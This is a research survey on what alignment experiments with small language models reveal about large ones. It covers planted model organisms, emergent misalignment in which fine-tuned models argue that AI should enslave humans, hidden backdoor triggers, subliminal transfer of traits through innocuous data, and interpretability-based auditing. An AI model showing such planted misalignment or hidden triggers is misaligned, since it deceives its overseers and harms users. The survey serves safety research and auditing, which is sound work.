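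The upper bounds are high because each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens, enough for 11 to 95 responses. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million responses, none of them harmful. The lower bound can improve much faster, but it can only show that a model is capable of harm, not that it is safe. The lower bound also depends on the definition of harm. Most of these experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

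Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use model checking, a technique for verifying systems that move between a finite number of states. Each state is a partial text. At every step, their program keeps the most likely next tokens until it reaches a chosen total probability, such as 80%, or a maximum number of tokens, such as 15. It combines all the other tokens into one end state that it doesn't explore further.

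The tests covered models with up to 7 billion parameters and continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. For five tokens after "The player won because", the largest run on Mistral 7B had about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The computed probability that the text would lean toward male terms was 3.65%. This is exact for the explored part of the tree of continuations, but if each step covers 80% of the probability, five steps cover only about a third of it. The true figure could then be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%.

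Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with near-synonyms such as "athlete", "champ" and "contestant", which changed the probability of male terms considerably. A guarantee about one prompt's outputs may therefore not hold for another prompt with almost the same meaning.

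## Alignment results obtained today on small models

A language model with a billion parameters is about 3,700 times larger than the digit classifier with two hidden layers and 1,600 times smaller than the larger DeepSeek-V4. Safety researchers run many of their experiments on models of roughly this size because they have the resources to train dozens of them. They mostly want to learn about much larger models, so they depend on results transferring from small transformers to larger ones, as much as the MNIST researchers depended on transfer to language models.

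### Planting a behaviour on purpose

Methods for finding hidden misbehaviour in language models are hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers can instead test them on a model organism, a model in which they have planted a behaviour, and compare an auditor's findings with what they planted. They usually plant the behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished chat model further on a small, specialized dataset. The dataset might contain conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, or invented articles that describe it.

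Emergent misalignment is one of the best-known behaviours studied this way. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes answered unrelated questions maliciously, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier model organisms had needed 32 billion. They fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, instead of code. Their organisms gave coherent answers up to 99% of the time, compared with 67% before. They could even produce the effect by changing a single weight matrix from $W$ to $W+uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors.

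This made emergent misalignment much cheaper to study, but it is evidence of transfer from large models to small ones and doesn't show whether a discovery made first in a small model would hold in a large one. Model organisms of different sizes are also hard to compare because their training usually differs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained its emergent-misalignment organisms for two passes through the data at 7 to 20 billion parameters and seven passes at 70 billion, with different learning rates. It trained each smaller configuration five times, but the 70-billion-parameter models only once each because of the cost. A difference in results between the sizes could therefore come from the training recipe or from chance.

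### The same quirk from different recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training recipe matters when model size is fixed. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk into an OLMo model using seven recipes and repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, producing 61 model organisms in total.

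Six of the recipes fine-tuned a finished model using example conversations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers used each of these three methods with and without unrelated data. The seventh recipe was more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original DPO stage with the quirk added to some of the examples.

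A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until nearly all the organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 "students" by distillation, training fresh models on the answers of existing organisms. They then tried four interpretability methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracle led an investigator to the quirk when the oracle was given only activations from unrelated prompts.

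| Organisms | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |

A researcher who tested the oracle only on easy organisms would therefore greatly overestimate it. Szablewski and colleagues found no simple correction. Adding unrelated data, which had hidden quirks in earlier work, clearly lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the recipes changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the training data had little effect, though they tested this only on the cake quirk.

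The methods also worked best when they could compare a model organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a commercial model may not have an earlier version to compare it with, and even the developer may not have one from before an unwanted behaviour appeared.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that fine-tuning can also damage the model. They examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The organisms had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain their decisions. Their conversation quality was 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means that a classifier can't distinguish it from the original's. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage.

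Wang and colleagues recommend checking an organism's knowledge, conversation and naturalness as well as its planted behaviour. They also propose blending its weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

With $q=0.7$, for example, the model keeps 70% of every change that fine-tuning made. The aim is to keep the behaviour while removing most of the damage. In models with planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, this scaling preserved the models' abilities better than fine-tuning alone.

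Evidence is mixed on whether more natural model organisms are harder to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the most realistic training usually made quirks harder to find. But when Wang and colleagues tested 19 of the same organisms, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those with better general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. *The Model Organism Lottery* defines realism by how the behaviour entered the model, while Wang and colleagues define it by how little else changed. To know which matters more, researchers would need models that became misaligned by accident and whose hidden behaviour they already understood.

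### Subliminal learning on digits

Szablewski and colleagues gave each student a different base model from its teacher to avoid subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the best-known experiment, a language model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the lists, and the copy then also preferred owls. A misaligned model could perhaps pass on its misalignment in the same way, through data that looks harmless.

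Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect on MNIST. Kitkana and Arora repeated that experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The classifier is the two-layer network described earlier, with three meaningless auxiliary outputs added. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

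The student was trained without any digit images or labels, yet it classified 55% of the MNIST test images correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ contain the gradients of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. When the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap with the teacher's change is

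$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Suppose a network has two weights and one auxiliary output, the teacher's change was (3, 1), and the output's gradient is (1, −2). The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves in the direction (1, −2). This direction is mostly different from the teacher's, but its dot product with (3, 1) is 1, so the student also moves slightly toward the teacher. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step on digits, a small enough step by the student can't increase its digit loss and will usually reduce it.

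The argument holds only if the student and teacher start with the same weights. Otherwise, the student's auxiliary outputs would differ from the teacher's mostly for reasons unrelated to digits, and correcting those differences would push the student's weights in an unrelated direction.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to explain why the number of auxiliary outputs matters. The last hidden layer in this classifier has 256 neurons, but a correction based on three outputs can act on it along at most three directions, so adding outputs lets more of the teacher's change through.

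Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's gradient still pointed slightly toward better digit classification on 78% of the steps. Its average cosine similarity with the direction of better classification was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. But two random directions in a space with 270,093 weights typically have a similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative, and these random similarities cancel out over many steps.

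They then removed the part of each step that helped with digits. The student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%. The main benefit of using MNIST is that it makes such a clean experiment possible. With a language model, it would be hard to compute the exact direction of "liking owls" at every step or to repeat the whole experiment 100 times. The MNIST result also shows that the effect does not always depend on language, such as subtle associations between numbers and animals.

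### Where the digit result stops helping

Subliminal learning seems to work differently in language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen and Gemma models with 7 and 4 billion parameters. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed steering vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

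If the same thing happened on MNIST, training only the student's biases, which add fixed amounts to its activations, should be enough. Blank and colleagues tried this, and the student's accuracy stayed near 10%. They conclude that their explanation covers language models and leave the MNIST case to others.

Liminal training, a countermeasure to subliminal learning, also had different results in the two settings. It keeps the student close to its original outputs early on, then gradually relaxes the restriction. It had suppressed subliminal learning in small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora used it on MNIST, accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Researchers who had tested it on MNIST first would probably have abandoned it.

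Researchers disagree about whether the shared starting point is necessary for language models. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a student that was a copy of its 7-billion-parameter teacher named cats as its favourite in 68% of answers, up from 2%. For students of four other sizes from the same model family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because the link between a preference and particular numbers is essentially random, so only a network with nearly the same structure can recover the preference from the numbers.

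*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found weaker effects when the teacher and student did not share a starting point. The study used 160-million-parameter Pythia models and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical gain in those runs.

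| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are well above chance. The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough in an idealized case, not that it is necessary. The negative results from the 7-billion-parameter models remain unexplained. The effect may have been too small to detect in these models, or it may disappear in larger models or in models trained for chat. Many of the strongest Pythia results came from long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

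Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers use this kind of distillation, so choosing a different base model for the student is a useful precaution but doesn't guarantee that the teacher's preferences won't transfer.

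The signal itself also varies between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier, similar tests on larger chat models, most of the effect disappeared. A researcher who studied only Pythia might conclude that subliminal learning depends mostly on number frequencies, which is already false for the billion-parameter OLMo models.

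Two other findings affect how seriously to take the risk. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the preference often weakened or disappeared when the system prompt during testing differed from the one used in training. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, reports that language models can also pass on learned skills, which is closer to what happens on MNIST. In one experiment, the skill was computing the outputs of a small random network. The most successful student did better than a linear approximation could, but this was the best of three networks.

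### Proofs that use an explanation

Another group of small-model results uses an explanation of a network to prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring an understanding of how it works, but a language model has far too many possible prompts for this method.

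In the small transformers, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then raises the output score of whatever number it attends to. A proof can use this to check many inputs at once. In an idealized version, suppose the largest number in a list of four is 50, and each smaller number gets at most a twentieth of its attention weight before softmax rescales the weights. Even if the other three numbers are all 49, the head puts at least 20/23 of its attention, or about 87%, on the 50. If the head copies every number equally strongly, the model gets the answer right. The same check covers all 500,000 lists with a single 50 and three smaller numbers.

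Real weights don't exactly fit a simple description, so the researchers kept proofs short by replacing parts of the weight matrices with a simple description and a limit on the remaining error. They tested 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, because a simpler description leaves more unexplained. For proofs of the same length, a more faithful description gave a better guarantee. These results suggest that a useful measure of understanding is how much accuracy one can prove from an explanation in a given number of steps.

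The unexplained part makes this approach hard to extend. Imagine 100 leftover terms, each equal to plus or minus 0.01 with no pattern. They mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that doesn't include a check of each term has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a bound of 1, about 10 times too large. If the next layer has a similar problem, the bound can become 100 times too large. Checking every term would fix this but make the proof long again. The researchers identified this buildup of patternless error as a central challenge, and it resembles the way ranges widen in bound propagation. A large language model has many more layers and far more that nobody has explained.

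Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 Small prove only that an attention pattern persists, not that the model does a task correctly. The two published heads for repeated names failed this test as a pair because one of them was unstable. Zhang and colleagues certified that two other first-layer heads, which are not part of the published explanation, both keep their top token on all 60 sentences at a radius of 0.0005, and on 54 at a radius of 0.002.

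This doesn't make the second pair a better explanation, because a head can be stable by doing the same thing whatever the text contains. Zhang and colleagues found a case like this in a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads, where removing either head left the accuracy at 100%. The head with the more stable attention was the less useful one. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when the researchers used the certificates to choose which head to remove, and 78.5% when they used gradients. The certificates helped only because the researchers already knew that this task needs a head whose attention follows the content.

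Certification has also been extended beyond tiny changes to the embeddings, to a set that contains five paraphrases of a sentence and all the blends between them. In a very small BERT model, this revealed differences between two heads that had looked identical under tiny changes. This is a promising way to cover text that people might write, but someone has to supply the paraphrases.

### Training lessons and transferred circuits

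Few studies directly test whether a result from one kind of model holds for another. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) does this for three lessons about fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on the reasons for a behaviour can make the behaviour generalize better than training on examples alone. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by teaching it to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. When every training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 95% of them.

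The lesson transferred, but perhaps for a different reason. An irrelevant opening sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set raised the rate to 63%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Explicit reasons also did better in similar experiments on concern for animals and resistance to shutdown, although the comparison texts in those experiments still contained some reasoning.

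A model can also lose ability when it trains on another model's writing. This happened in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers found the same kind of loss in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that others had trained to behave more safely. Mixing ordinary answers written by the Qwen model itself into that training restored most of its score on difficult science questions and kept the safer behaviour. Training on those answers only afterwards restored the score but weakened the safer behaviour.

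The third lesson is that even harmless further training can undo much of a safety improvement. It undid up to 88% of the improvement in one version of the 32-billion-parameter model, but at most 39% in a version that had first been trained on documents about its intended values. Each figure comes from one training run.

These results are encouraging for transfer, but they concern practical rules about training, which may hold across models more easily than claims about a model's internal parts. De la Fuente and Conmy also changed the task and data as well as the model size, and they acknowledge that none of the results was particularly surprising.

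Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested internal parts. They started with an importance score for every attention head and MLP block in a small model and trained a matrix to convert these into scores for a larger one. The larger model then ran with each component's activation set to

$$\tilde a=m\,a_{\text{clean}}+(1-m)\,a_{\text{corrupted}},$$

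where $m$ is between 0 and 1 and increases with the converted score. The corrupted activation comes from a prompt with the relevant information changed. Training adjusted the matrix so that the larger model gave its normal answers while keeping few components clean.

The table shows results for multiple-choice questions. The scores measure how faithful the circuits are across different sizes, and higher is better. An untrained matrix scores 0.25, or 0.28 in the last row, so the final column compares the two scores after subtracting this baseline from each.

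| Models | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above the untrained matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

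The transferred circuit scores about the same in the first row as in the other Llama rows. The first row looks like a complete success mainly because the direct method did unusually badly on the 3-billion-parameter model. In Qwen, transfer barely beat an untrained matrix, even when the larger model was only two or three times the size of the smaller one.

Some information does transfer in Llama. Scrambling the small model's scores made the result worse, so the matrix did use information about which components mattered. But training the matrix also requires running the larger model with altered activations. The method can save some work for people who have access to the larger model, but they can't use it to learn about that model from the small one alone.

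### Small stand-ins for large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are much more optimistic. They propose a law that would require every company releasing a frontier model to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and would be trained on the same data, then on the large model's outputs. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. Outside researchers could study the analog freely, and the company could apply their findings to the large model.

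The case for applying alignment results from small models to larger ones depends partly on evidence that different models represent the same concepts in similar ways. In one experiment, researchers found a steering vector that disabled a hidden trigger in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After a learned translation, the vector also reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In another experiment, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in the 8-billion-parameter version.

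This fits with the circuit results if models share concepts more than components. Two models could both have a direction for "refusal" but use different attention heads to compute it. Blank and colleagues similarly suggest that some effects of a steering vector are common to many models and others are specific to one. An analog might therefore be useful for finding steering vectors but much less useful for finding circuits.

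The 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 would also be 20 to 200 times bigger than its small analog, which would have between 8 and 80 billion parameters. In the steering experiments, the large model was at most 8 times bigger than the small one.

The other part of the argument, that abilities improve smoothly with size, doesn't guarantee that a small model will show in advance what a large one will do. Smooth improvement can still produce large changes in behaviour. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Researchers would have almost no successful attempts by the smaller model to study. DeepMind's researchers had this problem with Chinchilla, whose 7-billion-parameter version did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

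Changes can also be sudden during training. When Tang and colleagues tested versions of the Pythia models from earlier in training, subliminal learning from numbers stayed weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at different times in different models. The teachers already had strong preferences well before the rise, so measuring those preferences would not have predicted it. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their model organisms are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception.

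Upadhyay and colleagues address the dependence on training recipes, since an analog would share the large model's data and objectives. But the analog would also learn by distillation, which made quirks about 2.5 times harder for the activation oracle to find in *The Model Organism Lottery*. The effect might be smaller for an analog, because its architecture would be similar to the large model's, while the students in that paper had a different architecture from their teachers.

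Distillation might not pass on every hidden behaviour either. If outside researchers found nothing wrong with an analog, the large model might be safe, or it might have a problem that the small one didn't inherit. A developer could measure how often distillation loses a behaviour by planting known behaviours in copies of the large model, distilling each copy, and counting how many an auditor can still find in the distilled models.
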